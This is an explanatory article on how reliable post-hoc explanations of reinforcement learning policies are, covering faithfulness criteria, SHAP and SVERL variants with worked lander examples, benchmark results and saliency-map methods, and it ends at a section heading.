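# How reliable are post-hoc explanations of reinforcement learning policies? Methods beyond SHAP

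## What is a post-hoc explanation of a policy, and what would make it reliable?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. The agent learns a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and a person can't read its reasons from its numerical weights. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a policy, produced after training without making the policy itself any simpler. It can be a heatmap over a game screen, a decision tree that imitates the agent, a few clips of important moments, or a sentence.

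Researchers have produced such accounts for agents that control traffic lights, handle emergencies in power systems, and run heating and ventilation (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). A false account can itself cause harm in these settings. An engineer who trusts it may repair the wrong fault, or leave a real one unrepaired because the agent seems to respond to the right things.

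### A simulated lander

In a simplified version of LunarLander, a common test environment, an agent has to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad. At each time step the agent observes the craft's position, speed and tilt, which together form the state, s. It then chooses an action, a, which can be firing the main engine, the left thruster or the right thruster, or doing nothing. The simulator computes the next state and returns a reward, a single number. The reward might include a small penalty for fuel, a large bonus for a soft landing and a large penalty for a crash. The states, actions, rewards and the rule that leads from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for RL.

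The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, which here is one attempt from release to touchdown or crash. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 often reduces the weight of later rewards, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. At γ = 0.99, a landing bonus of 100 received a hundred steps from now adds about 37 to the return.

Three further quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The state value, V(s), is the return to expect if it follows its policy straight away. The advantage is the difference between them:

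A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose the craft is low and falling fast, and the Q-values are 80 for the main engine, 60 for the left thruster, 40 for the right thruster and 20 for doing nothing. The policy picks these actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. V(s), the average of the Q-values weighted by those probabilities, is 73. The main engine has an advantage of only +7, because the policy already picks it 80% of the time, while doing nothing has an advantage of −53. These values depend on the policy, so if the agent flew worse later in the descent, firing the engine now would have a lower Q-value.

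Someone who asks for an explanation of the lander could therefore be asking why it fired the engine, why it predicted a return of 73, or why the flight actually earned 20. Many agents compute the action and the predicted return with separate outputs of their networks. If the prediction depends mostly on height and the action mostly on speed, a correct explanation of one would be wrong for the other.

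### Kinds of explanation

The alternative to explaining a policy afterwards is to build one that people can read from the start, such as a small decision tree or a short program. Surveys call this intrinsic interpretability. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that a method described as "inherently interpretable" should not be assumed to be so by definition and needs the same tests as a post-hoc method. They were writing about language processing, where attention mechanisms had been considered inherently interpretable until several papers cast doubt on this.

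Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as the burn at 40 metres, and a global one describes how the lander behaves in general. Saulières adds a third category between them, explanations of a sequence of behaviour. Among works up to 2024, the survey counts 176 on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences. Of the 176, 54 are not post-hoc, because they learn a readable policy from the outset.

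Researchers have not agreed on one way to classify explanation methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorts them by whether they explain the immediate input to an action, the training process and environment, or long-term behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) sorts them by whether they single out features, time steps, training data or the structure of the model. The classes also overlap. For example, a policy in the form of a program shows both which features matter now and what the agent is pursuing in the long run (*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). For judging reliability, it is more useful to know what information each family of methods uses and how much of the agent it can access.

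| Family | Works from | Produces | Access to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SHAP, LIME) | One state and altered versions of it | A score for each input | Outputs only; some variants also use the network's internals |
| Saliency maps | One image | A heatmap over pixels or objects | Outputs for perturbation methods; gradients for the rest |
| Attention weights | One state, usually an image | Weights over regions of the input | An attention module inside the network |
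| Internal activations | Many states | Clusters or maps of the network's inner representation | Hidden layers |
| Counterfactual states | One state and an alternative action | A changed state in which the agent would take that action | Outputs; often a generative model trained on the agent's states |
| Surrogates | Many pairs of state and action | A tree, graph, program or set of rules | Outputs; sometimes Q-values |
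| Key moments | Recorded episodes | A short selection of states or clips | Q-values, or a record of rewards |
| Reward components | One state and two or more actions | Q-values split by type of reward | A reward split into parts, with a Q-value for each |
| Written accounts | A state and an action | A sentence | From a full model of the task to none at all |

Two of these families are only partly post-hoc. People read attention weights and reward components after training, but a designer normally has to build in the attention module or divide the reward beforehand. Surrogates have a different limitation. The tree that imitates the lander is readable, but Milani and colleagues stress that it explains the approximation and not the original policy.

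### Standards for judging an explanation

Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what determines the agent's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model reached its decisions would not need the explanation.

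Any test of faithfulness has to assume something about what faithfulness is. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature, without endorsing them. The first is that two models that make the same decisions reason in the same way. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions about them. The third, on which heatmaps rely, is that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This third assumption is false for the lander, because a descent of three metres per second is harmless at a height of fifty metres and fatal at two, so the contributions of speed and height depend on each other.

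The statement "the lander fired because of its tilt" can mean that tilt alone was enough to cause the action, or that the action would not have happened without the tilt. Suppose the policy fires a thruster whenever either tilt or sideways speed is off, and both are off. Tilt is then sufficient, but a normal tilt reading would not have changed the action. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace much of the disagreement between numerical tests to open choices: what the explanation is supposed to assert, which comparisons bear on it, and how to combine them. They treat faithfulness as a real requirement that is not fully specified until the explanation's purpose is known. This seems right for agents too, since an engineer looking for the cause of a crash may care whether the action would have happened anyway,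 while an operator may care more about what is enough to trigger it.

Faithfulness can also be a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the policy, so it will be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful it is, for which tasks and in which regions of the input. An explanation of the lander's policy might be good for the long descent but useless in the last two metres.

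A more modest standard is that an explanation should depend on the learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that whatever a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation of that learning should change when random numbers replace them. They compared a method that fails this test to an edge detector, an image filter that picks out contours. An edge detector run on the lander's screen would outline the craft and the pad neatly without using any policy. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because an explanation can vary with the weights and still be wrong. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result also depends on the task and the data used.

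Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, gave it a measure. Write E(s) for the explanation of state s, as a list of scores. The measure is the largest value, over all states s′ within a small distance of s, of

‖E(s) − E(s′)‖ / ‖s − s′‖

A large value means that some tiny change in the state produces a very different explanation. They set no threshold that every method should meet, and they doubted whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. *ExSum* (2022) illustrates the conflict between stability and faithfulness with a decision tree that splits on a single feature at its root. Suppose that feature is the lander's height and the split is at three metres. The lander's state is almost the same at 2.99 and 3.01 metres, but the two cases follow different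 branches, which may use entirely different features. A faithful explanation has to change abruptly at the split, and a method that smooths out the change gains stability by misdescribing the policy.

Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict what the agent will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and the explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. Some explanations contain the answer, so people who can see the explanation of the decision they have to predict can score well without understanding the agent.

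Researchers disagree about how close simulatability comes to faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models, uses prediction as the criterion, on the grounds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg listed forward simulation as one way to check faithfulness, but warned against inferring faithfulness from how well people perform a task with an explanation's help. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlights have no bearing on how the model decides. Successful prediction shows that an explanation carries information about behaviour, but not that the causes it gives are the real ones. A failed prediction,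 in turn, may be the reader's fault.

### An explanation that looks right and is wrong

Suppose the lander comes with a text generator that explains the agent's actions. When the craft tilts to the left, the agent fires the left thruster to push it back, and the generator outputs "I fired the left thruster because I was tilting to the left." A pilot would find this plausible. But suppose the network ignores tilt and reacts to sideways speed. A tilted craft soon drifts, so tilt and sideways speed rise and fall together in nearly every training flight, and the explanation fits almost everything the agent has ever done even though it names the wrong cause.

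The explanation would pass several of the standards. It is plausible, and it is stable because a slightly different tilt yields the same explanation. Someone who believed it would correctly predict the agent's actions in ordinary flights. But it is false, and this matters when something tips the craft over without making it drift. The engineer expects a correction, but the agent makes none until the craft has begun to slide, perhaps too close to the ground.

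An intervention, a deliberate change made to test a causal claim, would expose the error by changing the tilt reading while holding the speed fixed, to see whether the action changes. However, a tilted craft that is not drifting is rare in training, and a network's response to an off-distribution input, one unlike those it was trained on, may mean little. Randomising the policy network's weights could also help. Some generators are trained on explanations that people wrote for pairs of states and actions. Given the same state and action, such a generator would produce the same sentence for a scrambled network as for a trained one. Milani and colleagues caution against such rationalisations, which can raise trust in an agent without any grounding in how it decides.

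### Why methods from supervised learning do not carry over unchanged

Many explanation methods come from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to predict a label for each input. Milani and colleagues write that these methods are usually applied to policies by treating the state as the input and the action as the label. This is sound for a single decision, since a policy does map inputs to outputs, but it causes problems when decisions form a sequence.

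The lander's policy partly determines the inputs it is judged on, because each action affects the next state. An image classifier's labels have no such effect on the images it receives. If a decision tree copies the lander's action in 99 of every 100 recorded states, its one mistake, a late burn, may still put the craft somewhere the original never went, where the tree has no recorded examples to learn from. Milani and colleagues note this weakness of surrogates that learn by imitation. A surrogate with a small error rate across individual states can therefore produce a different flight.

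An action also matters for its later effects. A burn at 40 metres uses fuel immediately, but its benefit comes only at touchdown, many steps later. Scores over the current state can show which readings triggered the burn, but not what the burn achieves. Saulières separates works that explain an action by the features behind it (54 works) from those that explain it by its expected outcome, such as a later state or reward (31 works).

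Because of the same delay, faithfulness can mean two things. Milani and colleagues define fidelity by the model's prediction, as one would for a classifier. Cheng and colleagues report that RL researchers commonly remove the features or time steps that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. The two approaches can give different results. High above the pad, several actions may have nearly equal Q-values, so an input can determine which one the agent takes but hardly affect the return. Just above the ground, a slight change in thrust can turn a landing into a crash.

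Finally, when an agent sees only part of the state, its policy may be a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. A lander with such a policy might fire an engine because of a reading from twenty steps earlier, and scoring the features of the present observation could not reveal that.

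## How does SHAP explain an agent's actions, and where does it fall short?

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is the best-known method for scoring how much each input contributed to a model's output. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published it in 2017, and most of its users explain classifiers with it. Saulières notes that when researchers apply it to a policy, they compute scores for every state in one or more episodes to show how the policy behaves overall.

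### Shapley values

The scores come from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earn it together. Write v(C) for the payoff that a group C of players, known as a coalition, would earn by itself. With n players in all, player i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every coalition C that does not include i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The right-hand bracket is the amount that i adds by joining C. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of C arrive before i. So φᵢ is the average amount that player i adds across all possible orders of arrival.

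*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so each party gets a Shapley value of 1/3 despite the difference in seats.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with these four properties:

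- The shares add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty one.
- Players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- In a weighted sum of two games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of their shares in the separate games.

The proof guarantees a fair division of any v, even one that doesn't measure what the user wants to know. That mismatch causes much of the trouble with using SHAP to explain agents.

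### Filling in missing readings

For the lander, the players are the sensor readings, and v(C) is the action the policy would choose if it knew only the readings in C. But a neural network needs all its inputs in order to run, so something has to stand in for the missing ones. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, takes the substitutes from background data, a set of states recorded in earlier episodes. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

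1. Sample some coalitions of readings. Eight readings have only 256 coalitions, but 27 readings have more than 134 million.
2. For each coalition, keep the true values of the readings in it and replace the others with values from the background data.
3. Run the policy on the patched state and record the action.
4. Fit a linear model, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ, to the recorded actions. Here zⱼ is 1 if reading j kept its true value and 0 if not.

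The coefficients φ₁ to φₙ are the SHAP values, and φ₀ is the policy's average action on the background data. The fit gives most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. A coalition of k readings has a weight proportional to (n − 1) / [(n choose k) × k × (n − k)], so with eight readings in total, a coalition of one gets twenty times the weight of a coalition of four.

SHAP values therefore explain how an action differs from the average action. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) computed them for several agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. One agent took the same action throughout, and its SHAP values were negligible. This is correct, since no input ever moved the action away from its average, but the values don't explain why the agent settled on that action.

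### A correct score that misleads

Suppose a lander with a continuous throttle sets it by the rule

throttle = 0.9 × speed + 0.1 × tilt

Both readings are now 1, and both have a mean of 0 in the background data. The throttle is 0 when neither reading is known, 0.9 with speed alone, 0.1 with tilt alone, and 1 with both. Speed adds 0.9 whether it is added before or after tilt, so its SHAP value is 0.9. Tilt's is 0.1 for the same reason. These scores explain the throttle at this moment exactly.

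The lander normally earns a return of 100. If its speed reading is fixed at the mean for whole episodes, it earns 80, because it touches down too hard. If its tilt reading is fixed instead, it earns 10, because it stops making small corrections and the errors add up until it tips over. Tilt has a ninth of the SHAP value of speed, yet fixing it lowers the return by 90 points, compared with 20 for speed. An engineer who used the SHAP values to decide which sensor needs a backup would wrongly choose the speed sensor.

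### Tests on six control tasks

Engelhardt and colleagues checked how often this happens in practice. They used the continuous version of LunarLander and five simulated robots that have to move forward quickly. All six agents choose several continuous actions at once, such as the torque at each joint.

Their first experiment varied the background data. They recorded ten episodes per task, which gave about 1,700 states for the lander and 10,000 for each robot. They cut each set down to between 1 and 100 states, either by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the centre of each group. Then they used these smaller sets to compute SHAP values for 1,000 other states and compared the results with values based on 1,000 background states.

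With sampling, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of background states, N, as it does for any average of independent samples. Clustering gave smaller errors. On the lander, the fitted curves were 0.53 × N^−0.53 for sampling and 0.54 × N^−0.83 for clustering, giving errors of about 0.046 and 0.012 at 100 background states. Even with five states, the error was well below the natural spread of the SHAP values. Clustering is the better choice, since it took at most minutes, while computing the SHAP values could take hours. However, the errors were measured against a reference set of SHAP values, so the experiment shows that KernelSHAP's values converge with few background states, but not whether they describe the agent correctly.

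The second experiment is closer to that question. Engelhardt and colleagues gave each reading an importance score by averaging its absolute SHAP values over 1,000 states, dividing by the standard deviation of each action so that actions with a wide range would not dominate, and averaging over the actions. Then they hid one reading at a time from the agent by fixing it at its mean, and measured the return over 100 episodes. If importance for the action implies importance for the return, the importance scores and the returns should have a strong negative correlation.

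| Task | Readings | Actions | Correlation (r) | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.909 | 0.826 |
| LunarLander (continuous) | 8 | 2 | −0.829 | 0.687 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | −0.687 | 0.472 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.557 | 0.310 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.530 | 0.281 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.036 | 0.001 |

In Swimmer, SHAP is a good guide to which readings the agent needs. In HalfCheetah and Ant, SHAP importance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in return, and many readings with low scores matter more than readings with high ones. In Hopper, where a robot has to hop without falling over, SHAP is no guide, because hiding any one of the eleven readings cuts the return drastically and by nearly the same amount.

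Engelhardt and colleagues watched the episodes in which an agent failed without a supposedly unimportant reading, and saw the robot fall over or leave the range of positions that the task allows. They speculate that SHAP is less informative where a small error can end the episode, as in Hopper, than where the robot can't fall, as in Swimmer. This fits the invented lander, but they leave the cause to future work.

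An average return can also hide large differences between episodes. When the swimmer agent no longer received the angle of its front tip as an input, some episodes went very well and others very badly. The tip's angular speed is zero at both ends of its swing, so the agent couldn't distinguish the two, and it stopped moving when it acted as if it were at the wrong end.

To test whether hopping requires every reading, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new Hopper agents, each with one reading set to zero from the start. Most of these agents reached a return of about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original. Only the angles of the torso and thigh and the angular speed of the foot were harder to do without. So the original agent depended on most of its readings because of the policy it happened to learn, not because hopping requires each of them. The new agents have different policies,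 so their success doesn't show that the original agent's SHAP values were right.

Blinding is also an imperfect measure. If the hopper's torso angle is held at its mean while its angular speed indicates a fast rotation, the network receives an off-distribution input. Some of the lost return may come from the network's reaction to impossible readings rather than from the missing information. KernelSHAP has the same flaw because it also builds states from values that may be incompatible, so even a strong correlation between the two measures is weaker evidence than it appears.

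Engelhardt and colleagues also plotted SHAP values over time and warned that a change in an input's SHAP value does not necessarily mean its role in the policy has changed. In Swimmer, the sideways speed of the tip had a large positive SHAP value for one rotor until about the tenth time step, and a large negative one afterwards. This happened because the action had jumped, and since SHAP values must add up to the action minus its average, the largest of them had to jump as well. The same happens with the throttle rule. If speed and tilt both change from 1 to −1, the SHAP value of speed goes from 0.9 to −0.9, although the rule stays the same.

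Some sudden changes in SHAP values come from the method itself. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reports that on recordings of brain activity, the scores from DeepSHAP, a faster version of SHAP for neural networks, swung from frame to frame even when the signal varied smoothly and the model's output was stable. A user who sees a sudden change in SHAP values should therefore first check whether the agent's action changed too. If it did not, the scores are suspect.

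### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The invented lander has two correct explanations, one of its throttle and one of its return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argued that earlier users of SHAP had confused these kinds of explanation. Some had applied SHAP to an agent's value function, which is the agent's own prediction of its return, as if this would show what the agent needs to do well.

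Applying SHAP to an agent's value function doesn't show which features the agent needs to play well. In Tic-Tac-Toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every position. Every square therefore gets a Shapley value of zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. The agent would lose if it couldn't see those two squares, but the Shapley values don't reflect this because the value function predicts the return of an agent that sees the whole board.

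Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), keeps Shapley's formula and changes v(C). In its 2025 form it has three explanatory targets:

- For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of an action, averaged over the states the agent visits that match the present state on the readings in C.
- For outcomes, v(C) is the return the agent would actually get if it followed this averaged behaviour whenever it was in the present state, and its normal policy everywhere else.
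- For predictions, v(C) is the predicted return, averaged over the same matching states.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the differences with a self-driving car that passes two road signs. The first shows a right arrow and "10 miles", but the routes to the left and right are equally long. The second shows a left arrow and "2 miles", and a wrong turn there takes the car off the map. Each turn gives a reward of -1 and arrival gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first sign and 9 from the second. The car turns right at the first sign and left at the second.

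| Target | First sign: arrow | First sign: distance | Second sign: arrow | Second sign: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (actual return) | 0 | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (predicted return) | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first sign, the arrow affects which way the car turns but not how well the car does, so the arrow gets credit for behaviour and none for the outcome. Its score for the prediction is negative because a right arrow means the car is still far from its goal. At the second sign, a car that turned at random would get 4 on average. Either reading alone raises that average to 9, and the two readings share the gain of 5.

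Even for a single decision, inputs can rank differently by their effect on the agent's behaviour than by their effect on the outcome. Beechey and colleagues found that, in one position of a small gridworld, the agent's x-coordinate increased the probability of the best action more than its y-coordinate did. But the two contributed equally to the return, because x also made the worst action more likely.

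The car example also shows a weakness in SVERL. The car only follows the arrows, but SVERL gives the distance half the credit for its behaviour, because "10 miles" always appears with a right arrow and the turn can be worked out from the distance alone. If we instead assume that the car ignores distances and turns at random when it can't see an arrow, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance 0. SVERL's averages measure how much a reading reveals about the action, whether or not the network uses it. They would also give tilt some of the credit in the lander that reacts only to sideways speed.

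Alternatively, KernelSHAP fills in missing readings without regard to the known ones. A reading the policy doesn't use then gets a score of exactly zero, but the method has to run the policy on states that don't exist, such as a right arrow with "2 miles". Beechey and colleagues prefer their averages, partly because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. That is a poor reason to credit a sensor the network hardly uses when an engineer wants to know which one it relies on.

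Exact scores are also easy to misread. In the 2023 paper, the method's inventors gave a long, convincing explanation of why a taxi's y-coordinate contributed more to its return than its x-coordinate. The 2025 paper reports that the two values had been swapped by accident, and that the explanation had considered only some of the combinations of inputs.

### What FastSVERL makes computable

Exact SVERL scores require every subset of the features and an average over all |S| states, so the computation per explanation grows as 2ⁿ × |S|. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce FastSVERL, which replaces most of this work with neural networks. It trains one network to estimate v(C) for any state and any subset, using a special value to mark missing features. It trains a second network to turn these estimates into Shapley values for any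 state in a single pass. Explaining outcomes also requires another network that estimates the return of an agent with partial information.

They measured accuracy on small versions of Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a version with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available, the mean squared error of the outcome scores and of the estimates behind them fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is small compared with a large contribution but could be larger than a minor one. Errors in the first network also carried over into the second.

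Beechey and Şimşek then tested versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. The amount of training needed hardly changed. For explanations of behaviour, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million. A variant that replaces the first network with one randomly drawn matching state halved the total training time in the small game and was as accurate as training on exact values of v(C). Nobody can compute the exact answer for the larger versions. The networks converged reliably on them, but Beechey and Şimşek point out that the second network may have learned to explain the first one's approximations.

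FastSVERL can also update its explanations while an agent is still learning. When the policy changed quickly, errors rose sharply if the explaining networks were updated only once or twice per policy update, but stayed fairly low with ten or fifty updates. However, the experiments cover only discrete actions, and continuous states remain hard to handle because recorded experience covers them thinly. The results therefore don't yet explain what went wrong in tasks like Hopper.

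The newest method, *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), trains a single network to cope with hidden features and uses it both to choose actions and to compute Shapley values. In Tic-Tac-Toe and Minesweeper, it explained the expected return more accurately. It also attributes the agent's uncertainty about that return to individual features. However, the explanation is not fully post-hoc, because a designer has to build the agent with this kind of network.

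### The four difficulties

These problems come from four difficulties that any method of explaining a policy can run into.

*Representing missing inputs* is difficult for every method that compares what an agent does with and without some piece of information. The network needs a substitute for the missing input, and the choice of substitute affects the explanation. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) measured this effect for classifiers of synthetic movement data. It scored each way of filling gaps against the exact Shapley values for that kind of filling, with error defined as one minus the correlation between the two. On one dataset, filling hidden stretches of time with values from other recordings gave an error of 0.36. A learned model that fitted the gap to its surroundings had an error of 0.12, but another learned model had an error of 0.41, so a more realistic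 substitute helps only if the model that produces it is accurate.

An explanation can target the agent's action, its actual return or its own prediction of return. Even a clearly stated target can leave something out. *BXRL* (2026) points out that SVERL's outcome scores can be zero for a feature that is central to how the environment works, if knowing it would not improve the agent's decisions. For example, a steady wind that ruins every landing could score zero because the lander can do nothing about it. *BXRL* proposes letting users choose another measure of behaviour as the target.

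Inputs that depend on each other cause two problems for SHAP. Some vary together, like tilt and sideways speed. Changing only one produces an unlikely state, and changing both hides which one mattered. Other inputs combine in their effects. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several readings at once often wrecked an agent's performance even though it could do without any one of them, so scores for separate inputs can miss their combined effect. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021) partly addresses these problems for a robot arm. Its causal version of SHAP counts how changing one input affects the others, as well as the direct effect on the action. But the user has to specify which inputs influence which, and a mistake there would carry over into the scores.

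Any method that looks at one decision misses *effects that unfold over time*. SVERL's outcome scores cover the whole return, but the method hides information only in the state being explained. A lander with continuous readings almost never returns to exactly the same state, so this means hiding some readings for one step in a flight of hundreds. Scoring stretches of time doesn't necessarily help. On synthetic data with a regular walking rhythm, Papillon and colleagues got an error of 0.87 when they scored time windows and 0.22 when they scored joints, because every window contained much the same information.

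The 2023 version of SVERL also has a global form, which hides a feature in every state so that the effects accumulate. In one gridworld, it calculated that the x-coordinate contributed 1.43 to the return and the y-coordinate 0.64. Like Engelhardt and colleagues' blinding experiment, this is a closed-loop test, meaning that the agent keeps acting after the change. It therefore detects when a feature such as tilt has little immediate effect but matters a great deal later. But an agent without its tilt reading soon reaches states that the original would have avoided, so the score also reflects how well the impaired agent acts in those states.

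## How are saliency maps made, and do they depend on what the agent learned?

The landers in the earlier examples have at most eight inputs. An agent that plays an Atari game typically receives the last four frames of the screen, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, which makes 28,224 inputs. A saliency map scores the pixels or objects in such an image by their influence on the network's output and shows the scores as a heatmap. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) calls saliency maps the most common way to explain agents that see images.

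Some methods calculate this influence from the network's gradients. Others perturb the image and record how the output changes. These work for any agent because they need only its inputs and outputs. In the formulas below, I is the image, I′ is a perturbed copy, λ is a pixel, and q(I) is the Q-value of the action the agent chose for the original image.

### Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. The simplest map shows its size:

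S(λ) = |∂q(I) / ∂I(λ)|

Researchers call this Jacobian saliency because the table of gradients for every output with respect to every input is the Jacobian. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) credits Wang and colleagues with bringing it to deep RL in 2016. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a linear function, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradients are w₁ and w₂. For the throttle rule in the previous section, the gradients are 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for tilt in every state, whereas the SHAP values change with the state.

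Gradients take little computation, but they measure the effect of tiny changes to single pixels, which never happen in a game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues argued in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an unrealistic image, and that the resulting maps are hard to interpret.

Several variants try to produce cleaner maps. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead passes the output score back from layer to layer, dividing it among the neurons so that the total stays the same. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps Aᵏ of a convolutional layer, which are small images showing where the layer has detected a given pattern. It averages the gradient of the output over each feature map to get a weight αₖ, and then computes

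map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

and enlarges the result to the size of the screen.

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) tested these methods, apart from LRP, on agents that play Breakout and Seaquest. Plain gradients gave very noisy maps. Guided backpropagation gave the clearest ones and helped locate two programming errors in a network that was already scoring more than 3,000 points. Both errors were in the branch that estimates the state's value, where the gradients were strong but chaotic.

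Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation behaves much like an edge detector on image classifiers. Rosynski and colleagues concluded that it does not behave this way on RL policies, but their evidence does not rule it out, because they judged the maps by eye and did not randomise any weights. Their debugging does show that the maps respond to gross faults in a network. They found no sign that Grad-CAM singles out the object behind a particular action, such as a fish the submarine is moving away from.

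### Covering, blurring and masking

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image classifiers in 2014, slides a small square of one colour across the image. For the pixels under the square,

S(λ) = q(I) − q(I′)

The square is itself something new in the image. Greydanus and colleagues warn that it adds colour and edges, so a grey square might make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They designed their blur method to remove information while adding as little as possible. It has four steps:

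1. Make a blurred copy, B, of the current frame.
2. Blend it into the original around one location: I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M, pixel by pixel. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen location and fades out over several pixels.
3. Run the network on I′ and compare all its action outputs with the original ones: S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖². Here π is the list of logits, the raw scores that the network turns into action probabilities.
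4. Repeat for one location in every 5 × 5 block, which takes 256 runs for an 80 × 80 frame, and enlarge the result.

Blurring the ball in Pong makes the policy less certain where the ball is. Blurring an empty area changes almost nothing, so the method can't show that the agent is reacting to the absence of an object.

Greydanus and colleagues used agents that output both a policy (the actor) and a state value (the critic). They made a separate map for the critic from ½(V(I) − V(I′))², and the regions that most affected the actor were generally very different from those that affected the critic. The agents were also recurrent, but the blur changes only the latest frame, so the maps don't show the influence of information the network stored from earlier frames.

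Object masking gives each object a single score. Iyer and colleagues (2018) found the objects by template matching, which searches the screen for copies of stored pictures. They then covered each object and scored it by how much the Q-value of the chosen action dropped. Saulières describes the purpose as drawing the map over objects instead of pixels. This makes the map easier to read, but anything without a stored picture gets no score.

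### Random masks and image segments

If either of two ghosts is enough to make Pac-Man turn back, covering one at a time may change nothing. RISE and LIME, which both come from work on classifiers, cover several regions at once. RISE draws N random masks, each a coarse grid of visible and hidden cells enlarged to the size of the image, in which a cell is visible with probability p. It multiplies the image by each mask Mᵢ and computes

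S(λ) = (1 / pN) × Σᵢ q(I × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

A pixel's RISE score is approximately the average Q-value over the masks that leave that pixel visible. Since every score includes the general level of the Q-values, RISE maps tend to be nearly uniform, although the ranking of the pixels by score can still be informative.

LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It blacks out random combinations of superpixels, records the Q-value each time, and fits the same kind of linear model as KernelSHAP, with superpixels in place of readings. Each pixel's score is its superpixel's coefficient. LIME gives the most weight to samples closest to the original image, while KernelSHAP also gives high weight to samples with almost everything removed. The scores also depend on how the image is divided. If a superpixel contains both the ball and part of a wall,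 they get the same score.

### Explaining one action with SARFA

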